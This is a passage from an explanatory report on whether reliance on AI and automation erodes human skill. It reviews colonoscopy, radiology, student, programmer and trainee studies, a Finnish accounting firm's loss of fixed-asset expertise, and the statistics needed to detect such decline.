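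The Norwegian study also lacked a group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors did their last colonoscopies on average about 17 months after their first, and would normally have improved in that time. If AI had slowed their progress, the gains from ordinary practice could have hidden it. This is less of a problem for the experienced doctors, who had less left to learn and whose first and last phases were only about ten months apart.

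The experienced doctors may also have lost little when the AI was turned off, because it did not raise their detection rate even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may dislike the software and fail to use it well, and note that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who mostly ignore the software are unlikely to change how they work because of it.

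### Three years at a Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients evenly between the two kinds of room. Of 18,962 patients, the researchers analysed 4,712, half examined with the software and half without, matched on recorded characteristics. They tracked performance by plotting a running total of successes and failures, in which a lasting change in the detection rate appears as a change in slope.

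Detection without the software did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the software arrived got better at finding them unaided, and those who had started below 25% stayed about the same. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the study's authors were developers of the software. The study left out beginners. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

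*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors in the rooms without software found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres or larger, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter proposes that the green boxes draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study matched its patients rather than randomising them, so differences between the patients could also explain the results. If the letter is right, the software distracts doctors while it is on, and switching it off would solve the problem, unlike a loss of skill.

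### Six newly trained doctors

Orzeszko and colleagues compared six doctors at the start of their careers at a single Polish centre. Three had trained with detection software and three without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did afterwards without AI.

The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of their patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%), and seemed to spend about a minute longer on the inspection, although 38% of the times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors learned to look more thoroughly by checking the software's frequent alerts, including the false ones, which would be the opposite of never-skilling.

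Although the study included six thousand patients, it compared only three doctors with three others. Detection rates among trainees in an earlier study ranged from 14% to 36%, so a gap of five points could easily reflect who happened to be in each group. The doctors also had different mentors, and nobody recorded their detection rates during training. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it can't show that AI makes better doctors.

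### Can all of these findings be right?

The Polish and Norwegian results differ less than they appear to, because the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio comparing the period after AI with the period before it was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Their starting detection rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283 ÷ 0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76, the low end of the interval, gives odds of 0.300. That corresponds to a detection rate of 0.300 ÷ 1.300, or 23.1%, which is about five percentage points below the starting rate.

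The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. Both studies are consistent with an odds ratio in that range, which would mean a fall of roughly two to five points from the Norwegian starting rate. The two odds ratios differ by about 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than the usual threshold for statistical significance, so chance alone could explain the disagreement.

They were far from identical.

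| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | What counted as a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On AI-free days, while using AI on others | At least one adenoma or cancer |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 less so | After the AI had gone | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Okumura and colleagues | Staff of one centre, no beginners | In rooms without AI, over three years | At least one adenoma |
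| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | After training with or without AI | At least one adenoma |

Pedersen and colleagues mainly attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish decline could be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but the Japanese study counts against it. Doctors there also alternated between working with and without the software, for much longer, and their unaided detection did not decline. Alternating therefore can't be enough to cause a decline, unless three years of ordinary improvement concealed one.

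The difference between the studies' measures may matter more. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, detection software raised the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If doctors come to rely on the software, they will probably stop looking for these tiny growths. The Polish study counted them, while the Norwegian measure excluded anything under 5 millimetres. A loss limited to tiny growths would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland. Tiny polyps seldom become cancer, so such a loss would be less serious for patients, although it would still mean that the doctors were searching less well.

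The two studies also differed in their patients and software. The Norwegian study included people with inflammatory bowel disease, who at first made up about a quarter of the less experienced doctors' patients, while the Polish study excluded them.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Mori told the magazine that more studies were needed to confirm the deskilling effect. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in random order. Such a trial could separate the effect of AI from that of a busy winter, provided each doctor did enough colonoscopies.

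### Radiologists

Most studies of mammogram reading measure how AI suggestions affect radiologists' accuracy while they are using them, not whether their skills decline, though these studies are often cited as evidence of deskilling. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong, compared with about 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

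That is automation bias, and the radiologists may have kept all their skill but failed to use it. They had not spent months working with the system beforehand, and the experiment did not test whether they read any worse once the suggestions stopped. In a pilot study by Chen and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists read mammograms first without AI and then with it. This order can show how the AI's suggestions influenced them, but not how long-term use of AI affects unaided reading.

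The best evidence that AI helps in breast screening comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial compared AI-supported reading with the standard practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard practice, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (Sánchez). The difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was no worse. AI also cut the reading workload by 44%.

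Reading far fewer mammograms might weaken a radiologist's skill over time, but the trial did not test this. It randomised women, not radiologists, and assessed the AI-supported readers with the AI present. To find out whether they had lost any skill, the researchers would have needed to measure their unaided reading before the trial and again after a long period with AI. If the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, working with AI could also have made them worse at standard reading, which would have made AI look better by comparison. Budzyń and colleagues raised the same concern about colonoscopy trials.

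*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* examines how three senior radiologists' detection of lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, changed after they stopped using AI. It starts from 980 CT scans they had interpreted before they ever used AI for chest scans. They then used AI to look for nodules for about 26 months before giving it up. Two years of routine use is a far more realistic exposure than three months of alternating days. But with only three radiologists, a change in either direction could reflect what happened to those three people over two years, and would be weak evidence about radiologists in general.

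## Do beginners who work with AI still learn the job?

Unlike the pilots and most of the doctors described so far, beginners have not mastered their work before a machine takes over part of it. In randomised experiments, people who practised with an AI that supplied answers usually did worse without it than people who had practised alone. Those whose AI made them do the work themselves learned as much as other students, and in one trial more. But most of these experiments lasted minutes or weeks, and there is much less evidence from workplaces.

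### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is the lasting change that shows later and without help. Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork reviewed the research on this distinction in 2015. One can improve while the other gets worse. For example, people who practise several kinds of problem mixed together often do worse during practice than people who work through one kind at a time, but better on a later test. People practising mixed problems have to work out which method each one needs. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call obstacles like this "desirable difficulties".

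Effort helps people learn. Recalling a rule strengthens the memory of it more than rereading it does, and a wrong attempt shows the learner what she has misunderstood. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people acquire an ability by attempting, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading finished proofs. But struggle isn't always useful, and someone with no idea how to begin may learn more from a worked example. Greengrass describes the "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps a novice becomes redundant or even disruptive once she has a framework of her own.

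An AI that supplies answers improves a beginner's work and removes the effort of producing it, so a supervisor can't judge from the quality of the work whether the beginner is learning. If a trainee tax officer's AI-drafted assessments are all correct, she may have learned the rules from the drafts, or she may have forwarded them without learning the rules.

### A thousand students and two chatbots

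*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. About fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session the teacher gave a lesson, the students practised, and then they sat an exam on the same ideas without laptops, books or notes. Practice and exam marks both counted towards their grades.

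During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time. The rest had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had hidden instructions, written with teachers, to give step-by-step hints instead of answers. The researchers also gave it the correct solutions.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with no AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group with no AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. These percentages are relative to the no-AI group's marks, so if that group had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

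The students could not tell how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*. People misjudge themselves without AI too. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their performance. Employers should therefore not rely heavily on trainees' own reports of whether an AI is helping them learn.

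Most students with GPT Base asked it for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time, and many copied its mistakes. Part of the harm may therefore have been mis-skilling. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in giving hints and in having the correct solutions, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the two. Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice marks, but the exam showed no measurable gain in learning. The experiment covered only one school, and it tested students in the same session as the practice, so it could not show how much they remembered months later.

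### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Experienced workers become beginners again when they learn a new tool. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers, nearly all with at least four years' experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could produce a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

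Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reported that the developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 in Anthropic's figures. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults), a skill people need to check an AI's code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

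The AI assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some developers spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to it. However, everyone who had the assistant finished both programs, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways that developers used the assistant.

| What the developers did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
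|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

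The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers without AI. But they chose how to use the AI, and more curious or capable developers may ask better questions and would perhaps have done well on the quiz anyway. The group with the best score also had only two people.

Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which encourages people to hand the work to AI, though deadlines at work do the same. They also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In two of their early trials, between a quarter and a third of the developers who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.

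### Giving up sooner

Ten to fifteen minutes with an AI can change how people later work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Some participants worked on a series of problems with a chatbot that already had the correct solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

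| Last three problems, all without AI | Solved, never had AI | Solved, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

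Because this chatbot was reliable, the results suggest that an AI can do harm even when it makes no mistakes. This matters for interpreting the Turkish experiment, because current systems make far fewer errors in school maths than GPT Base did.

These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, though, and can't have lost that skill in fifteen minutes. The others had practised more by the time they reached the last three problems. Liu and colleagues think that people who get used to instant answers start to find unaided work slow, and miss the chance to discover what they can do alone. Nobody tested the participants again later, so we don't know whether either effect lasts even an hour.

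In the second experiment, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This resembles the pattern among the programmers, but the two groups may have already differed in ability or motivation. People who said they had ignored the chatbot solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had one. Both of these groups had worked unaided, so they probably differed in ability or motivation in ways that the easy first test did not pick up.

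Researchers can get around this problem by varying how tempting the help is. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly made AI help cheap for some people and expensive for others as they solved logic puzzles. People with cheap help asked for it more, and their scores improved less between the first and last phases, by 1.32 compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.95 for those with none. This order is consistent with reliance on help reducing learning, but even the largest difference could easily be due to chance.

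### AI tutors in a university and in middle schools

The most favorable result for AI comes from *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study that compared an AI tutor with experienced teachers. The 194 physics students studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. Each student learned one topic in class and the other with the tutor, assigned at random. The class used active learning, in which students work on problems together while the teacher gives feedback. On tests before and straight after the lessons, students gained about twice as much from the tutor as from the class, in less time.

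According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin designed the tutor around the same activities as the class and gave it the feedback notes he planned to use there. It was instructed to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. This helps to explain why the result differed from the Turkish one, where GPT Base did the students' practice for them. The Harvard tutor took over the teacher's role, and students still did the practice themselves.

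The trial covered only two lessons, and teachers who had helped develop the tutor also ran the study. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024) reports that they recommend using such tutors to introduce difficult material, so that class time can go to advanced problems and group work.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested a similar idea for much longer, with students who were behind in maths. Their trial ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, in their daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included some other maths software.

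Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 for students who took part throughout the second year. Human tutoring yields about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student per year, while this one costs about $15.

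Khanmigo may have contributed little to this. The students did about 30 minutes more practice a week on Khan Academy, and judging by earlier research on the site without AI, the extra practice alone would produce a similar gain. Although 96% of students tried the tutor, the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One student wanted Khanmigo to give the answer because they saw no point in trying again after getting it wrong.

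Khan Academy later made the chat window open by default, but students did not use it detectably more. Its founder, Sal Khan, concluded in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the tutor had to be part of the exercises and that "productive struggle" had to be harder to avoid. Because few students talked to Khanmigo when they had the choice, the trial shows little about how well it teaches those who do.

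Motivation may also explain why other studies report more favourable results. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking* pooled 29 experiments and quasi-experiments and found an average gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. The gain was 0.86 for students who were good at managing their own learning and 0.28 for those who were not. These averages are hard to compare with the exam in Turkey unless students in the pooled studies also took their final tests without AI.

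### Who makes the attempt?

The harmful designs let the AI attempt the problem, while the better ones have it respond to the learner's attempt. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a clear example of the better design, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Most aspects of their communication improved, by about 0.98 standard deviations. A benefits agency could train new staff this way to explain a refusal to an upset claimant.

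The same paper cautions that researchers have randomised the software or the type of feedback it gives, as in a semester-long trial with 329 students, but not learners' thinking itself. The better designs could plausibly work by keeping people thinking, but no experiment has shown this directly.

Good hints also depend on the AI having the right answer, and they help only people who use them. Someone who finds a tutor annoying can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Liu and colleagues call usage limits and chatbots that teach by questioning "band-aids", because people are still tempted to hand over the work. That seems too pessimistic about GPT Tutor, which avoided most of the harm, although students could use it only in supervised sessions that ended in an exam. An employer could copy those conditions in a training course, but less easily in ordinary work, where someone is waiting for the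 answer.

### Trainees the expert no longer needs

Most workplace training happens during tasks that the organisation needs done anyway. If a machine lets an expert do these tasks alone, trainees can lose the chance to practise without anyone deciding to cut their training. Matthew Beane described this in *Shadow Learning*, a 2019 study of robotic surgery. He observed traditional and robotic operations at five sites over two years, and interviewed people about surgical training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

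In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands. A trainee starts with simple tasks, such as holding tissue out of the way, and takes on harder parts of the operation as she improves. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and doesn't need much help. Giving the controls to a slower trainee prolongs the operation and adds risk. Trainees therefore spent much of their time watching.

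A minority still became competent, often by going against their hospitals' norms. They specialised in robotics early at the expense of general training, rehearsed away from real operations, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane warned that the profession was getting overly specialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand.

An AI advisor could displace trainees as Beane's surgical robots did, even though those robots were not advisors and the surgeon made every decision and movement. A procurement manager who once asked a junior colleague to summarise a sixty-page tender can now get the summary from an AI in a minute, so the junior has no reason to read the tender. The classroom experiments don't measure this kind of loss, because every student in them was given the problems to work on.

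AI can also provide some practice. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviewed three trials with 281 medical students who had no surgical experience. In one, students scored better with an AI tutor than with a human expert, and in another there was no significant difference. But these students were learning basic skills, and exercises can't fully replace taking part in real operations.

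### Never-skilling in medicine

In *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Ke and colleagues are concerned that doctors who train with AI may never learn basic clinical reasoning. They expect this never-skilling mainly early in training. Cottingham (2026) outlines the three processes they propose: students who get answers from an AI don't learn to reason through a case, don't learn when to trust the AI and when to check it, and stop monitoring their own thinking for signs of doubt. Together these would make the problem hard to spot, because a student who could not work out a diagnosis would also be bad at recognising a wrong one. Oakley (2026), in *Never-Skilling*, adds that such trainees can look competent for as long as they have the AI.

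The article is a Perspective, a format for argument rather than new experiments. Tsim and colleagues cite some evidence about trainees, but it is only suggestive. In one report, a second-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) had a flawless AI-generated note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. In an experiment, misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than with no explanation. This shows that AI can mislead students while they are using it, but doesn't show that they failed to develop a skill. When working without AI, the three newly trained Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with it did slightly better than three who had learned without it, but the comparison is too small to support a conclusion.

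The evidence for never-skilling in medicine therefore comes mostly from the psychology of learning and from short experiments with students and programmers. Never-skilling is a reasonable inference from this evidence, but a direct test would have to follow medical trainees with different access to AI for several years and then examine them without it. This study would become harder to run as AI use spreads. In one survey cited by Tsim and colleagues, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

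*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that medical schools should perhaps restrict AI in clinical care until trainees have basic competence. Trainees would then practice on work that an AI would otherwise do for them. But a blanket ban would rule out tutors like the one at Harvard, so it makes more sense to restrict tools that supply diagnoses than tools that question students about the diagnoses they make themselves.

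### Good experts without successors

An institution can lose its next generation of experts even if its current ones get no worse. In the earlier example, an agency's reviewers catch 80% of the 200 errors its AI advisor makes each year. Suppose the agency has forty reviewers and four retire each year. Their replacements learned the job by approving AI drafts and catch only 40% of errors.

After one year, the team as a whole catches 76% of errors, and 48 wrong decisions go out instead of 40, an increase few managers would notice. After five years, 80 go out. After ten years, when everyone left on the team learned the job with AI, 120 go out.

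To detect the problem, the agency would have to test newcomers without AI and compare them with earlier newcomers at the same stage, which requires records from before the AI arrived. Testing the experienced reviewers would not reveal it, because they are as good as ever, and neither would the newcomers' ordinary work, because most of the AI's drafts are correct. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* uses the term "stock-formation gap" for this difference between the skill a workforce has now and the skill its beginners are forming.

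Some evidence suggests that newcomers practise differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared successive cohorts and found that newer ones practised in a way consistent with AI assistance. Neither differences in skill nor established users taking up AI could explain the change, but the comparison did not prove that AI caused it.

The longer the agency waits, the harder the loss is to repair. After one year, it has 36 experienced reviewers to teach four newcomers, but after nine years it has only four to teach 36. Training the newcomers properly would also slow the daily work, and an employer that pays for it may lose the trained staff to a competitor. The agency could instead try to hire experienced reviewers from elsewhere, but other agencies that adopted the same advisor at the same time would be short of them too.

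## How does an organisation lose an ability, and how could it notice?

An organisation loses an ability when nobody on its staff can do the task any more. The best-documented case is a Finnish firm whose accountants relied on software for seven years and then had to work without it. The firm's ordinary records didn't show the loss of skill, because the software did the work correctly. Small units would generally have the same trouble, since even a serious decline in skill can take hundreds of routine cases to detect, though tests designed to detect it need far fewer.

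### Seven years with the same software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the firm, which they call AccComp, in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). It has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units does the bookkeeping for other companies. Their fuller account, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), draws on 25 interviews with 16 people.

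The lost ability was fixed asset management, which means tracking the value of a client's buildings, machines and vehicles as they age. A company writes off part of each asset's price every year. In Finland, the amount it writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return, and an accountant has to record the difference. If nobody does, the differences accumulate until the books no longer match and the cause is hard to trace. Official guidance gives little practical help, so accountants learn the task mainly by doing it.

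In 2008 AccComp bought software that did nearly all of this. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures for both the accounts and the tax return. It laid them out like the tax office's form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The supplier updated it whenever the law changed. Errors in the reports, which had been frequent, almost disappeared.

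AccComp took some precautions. It chose software that could explain its calculations, and it appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One of them often stopped listening during the training, because the software already took account of the new rules. Another copied the software's suggested replies when the tax office had a question. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they submitted them without checking them closely.

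### What the firm could no longer do

In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced the software with a single system for all accounting work, because they wanted a simpler and more uniform set of programs. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They asked for some features to be added but couldn't say exactly which ones they needed, because the old software had carried out steps they didn't know existed. The managers left out the function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax return, because they thought it was a "luxury feature". The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

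Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the missing entries and produced correct tax reports. According to one accountant, the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. A client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. When the head of the unit asked where certain numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant said they came from the software's report.

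The change also hurt the staff. One accountant, who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 that another had never done the task without the software, so hers was a case of never-skilling rather than deskilling.

To recover, the accountants opened old client records in the software's offline version, copied its report forms into spreadsheets and reverse-engineered its method. They studied the manual and the tax law, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own manuals. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the team's skills were clearly improving.

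The recovery was easier because the old software followed fixed rules, so people could reconstruct its method from its results, and because its supplier still employed people who knew the task. Reconstructing the method would be much harder for an office that had relied on a neural network. The accountants had wanted the old functions back, while the managers thought the knowledge should be in people rather than in a program. AccComp later tried to add some automation to the new system while keeping up the staff's skills.

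### Four loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of causes and effects that feed back on one another. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, and a reinforcing loop makes the change larger. The diagram starts with a task that was burdensome because the law was complicated and some clients owned many assets.

People can reduce the burden by doing the task attentively until they are good at it. This first balancing loop, the "mindfulness loop", consists of knowing which steps the task involves, keeping up with the rules, and checking the results. It works slowly because skill takes time to build. The second, the "reliance loop", reduces the burden at once by giving the task to the software. An organisation can use both, as AccComp's managers intended to do.

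Reliance also creates the first reinforcing loop. Because the software was nearly always right, the accountants became complacent and neglected all three parts of attentive work. They stopped following the software's steps, lost interest in new legislation, and accepted the software's reports without question. Their skill declined, which would have made the task harder if they had needed to do it themselves. That made the software more necessary, so they relied on it more.

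The other reinforcing loop involves the managers. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so they saw no reason to enforce the precautions they had taken. They encouraged most accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and they never tested anyone's knowledge of fixed assets. With less pressure to keep up their skills, the accountants paid even less attention to the task. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that strict professional standards could counteract this in places such as hospitals, where the public expects doctors to stay competent.

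In both reinforcing loops, the software does harm because it works reliably. If it had failed every few weeks, the accountants would have had to keep practising, and the managers would have had to make sure they could. Even the explanations may have added to the complacency, since staff knew they could look up the method at any time and so seldom did.

This is a plausible account of AccComp, but it covers only one firm, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves. The researchers arrived after the loss and relied on people's memories of how it happened. Nobody had tested the accountants in 2008 or 2015, so the size of the decline is unknown, and the interviews can't show how strong each loop was. Practising accountants found the model convincing, but that is weak evidence that it is correct. The researchers also came across the case because something had gone wrong.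 Other firms may have used the same software for years and kept their skills, or lost them and never needed them again. A comparison of similar firms, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues proposed in 2018, would help show how common AccComp's experience is.

### Forgetting without automation

Organisations can also lose ability without automating anything. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) analysed the hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar, an airliner it produced between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft makers usually need less labour for each successive plane, because workers get better at their tasks. Lockheed did too at first, and its 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, reaching a second peak at the 181st plane in 1980.

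In the standard model of learning, a firm's experience is the number of planes it has built, which can only increase. Benkard used a model in which experience also fades:

*experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month*

Here δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Benkard's main estimate was 0.96, which leaves 61% of the original experience after a year (0.96¹²). Including this loss in the model explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the standard model had left unexplained.

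Individual workers may not have forgotten anything. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not get them back when orders recovered. A union agreement also gave existing staff priority for better jobs, so a single vacancy could cause as many as ten people to change position, and each might need retraining. Benkard could not separate the effects of turnover and individual forgetting. A second version of the plane, introduced in 1978, added to the rise in hours, because only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other.

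AccComp's loss of its key user was a small example of the same thing. An AI advisor could have this effect even if nobody leaves, by reducing the number of cases people work through themselves. Suppose an office handles 100 cases a month by hand and loses 4% of its experience each month, as Lockheed did. The office's experience will level off at 2,500 cases, because 4% of 2,500 is 100, the number it gains each month. If an advisor then takes over all but 10 cases a month, experience falls to about 1,630 after a year and approaches 250.

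The true rate for office work could be quite different. Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry, and noted that researchers had so far found it only in aircraft, shipbuilding and service franchises. These all depend heavily on labour and have high staff turnover, so an office with a stable workforce might lose much less.

### Why nobody notices

For seven years, AccComp's reports were correct and its managers had nothing to investigate. In his Social Europe essay, Šucha argues that nobody in an institution has the job of noticing when it loses an ability. A manager who automates a team meets a budget target, but nobody's objectives include making sure the institution could still function without the system in five years.

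Managers can't count on staff to report the problem either. It is reasonable to think that a surgeon who operates every week with an AI assistant may not notice a decline, but the experimental evidence concerns people who stopped practising completely. *When AI Takes Over* (Dinerstein, 2025) summarises experiments in which people learned to translate Latin, predict what a piece of computer code would do, or trace a line with the mouse controls reversed. They predicted how well they would do after a break of one to three weeks. They expected to get worse, but foresaw only 47% of their actual decline in Latin, 41% in coding and 72% in tracing. Other people who predicted the learners' results were more accurate, though still too optimistic.

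The participants had only just learned these skills, and a caseworker with ten years' experience may judge her own ability more accurately. But the participants at least knew they had stopped practising. Kornell and Hausman (2017) describe a general tendency to expect future performance to match current performance, perhaps because people can see how well they are doing now but can't see themselves learning or forgetting. When people work with an AI advisor, the current performance they see is partly the machine's.

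Some people also underestimate how much of the work AI does. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say over whom to hire. But AI had often helped to define the job's requirements, draft the criteria for judging interviews, and summarise what candidates had said, so the recruiters were choosing from material that AI had already selected and shaped. Surati and colleagues also found signs of deskilling, especially among junior recruiters, though they relied on what recruiters told them and did not test anyone's skills.

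### How many cases does it take?

An organisation could try to detect a loss of skill by watching its ordinary results, and statisticians can calculate how many cases this would take. A good example is the fall in Polish doctors' adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, which *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats as possible evidence of skill decay.

Suppose a clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Statisticians call this 80% chance the test's power. The number of cases the clinic needs in each period is roughly

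*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The figure 7.85 follows from the chosen power and threshold. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance, and here it comes to 0.377. The difference between the rates is 0.06, or 0.0036 when squared. The clinic therefore needs 7.85 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036, or about 820 colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it.

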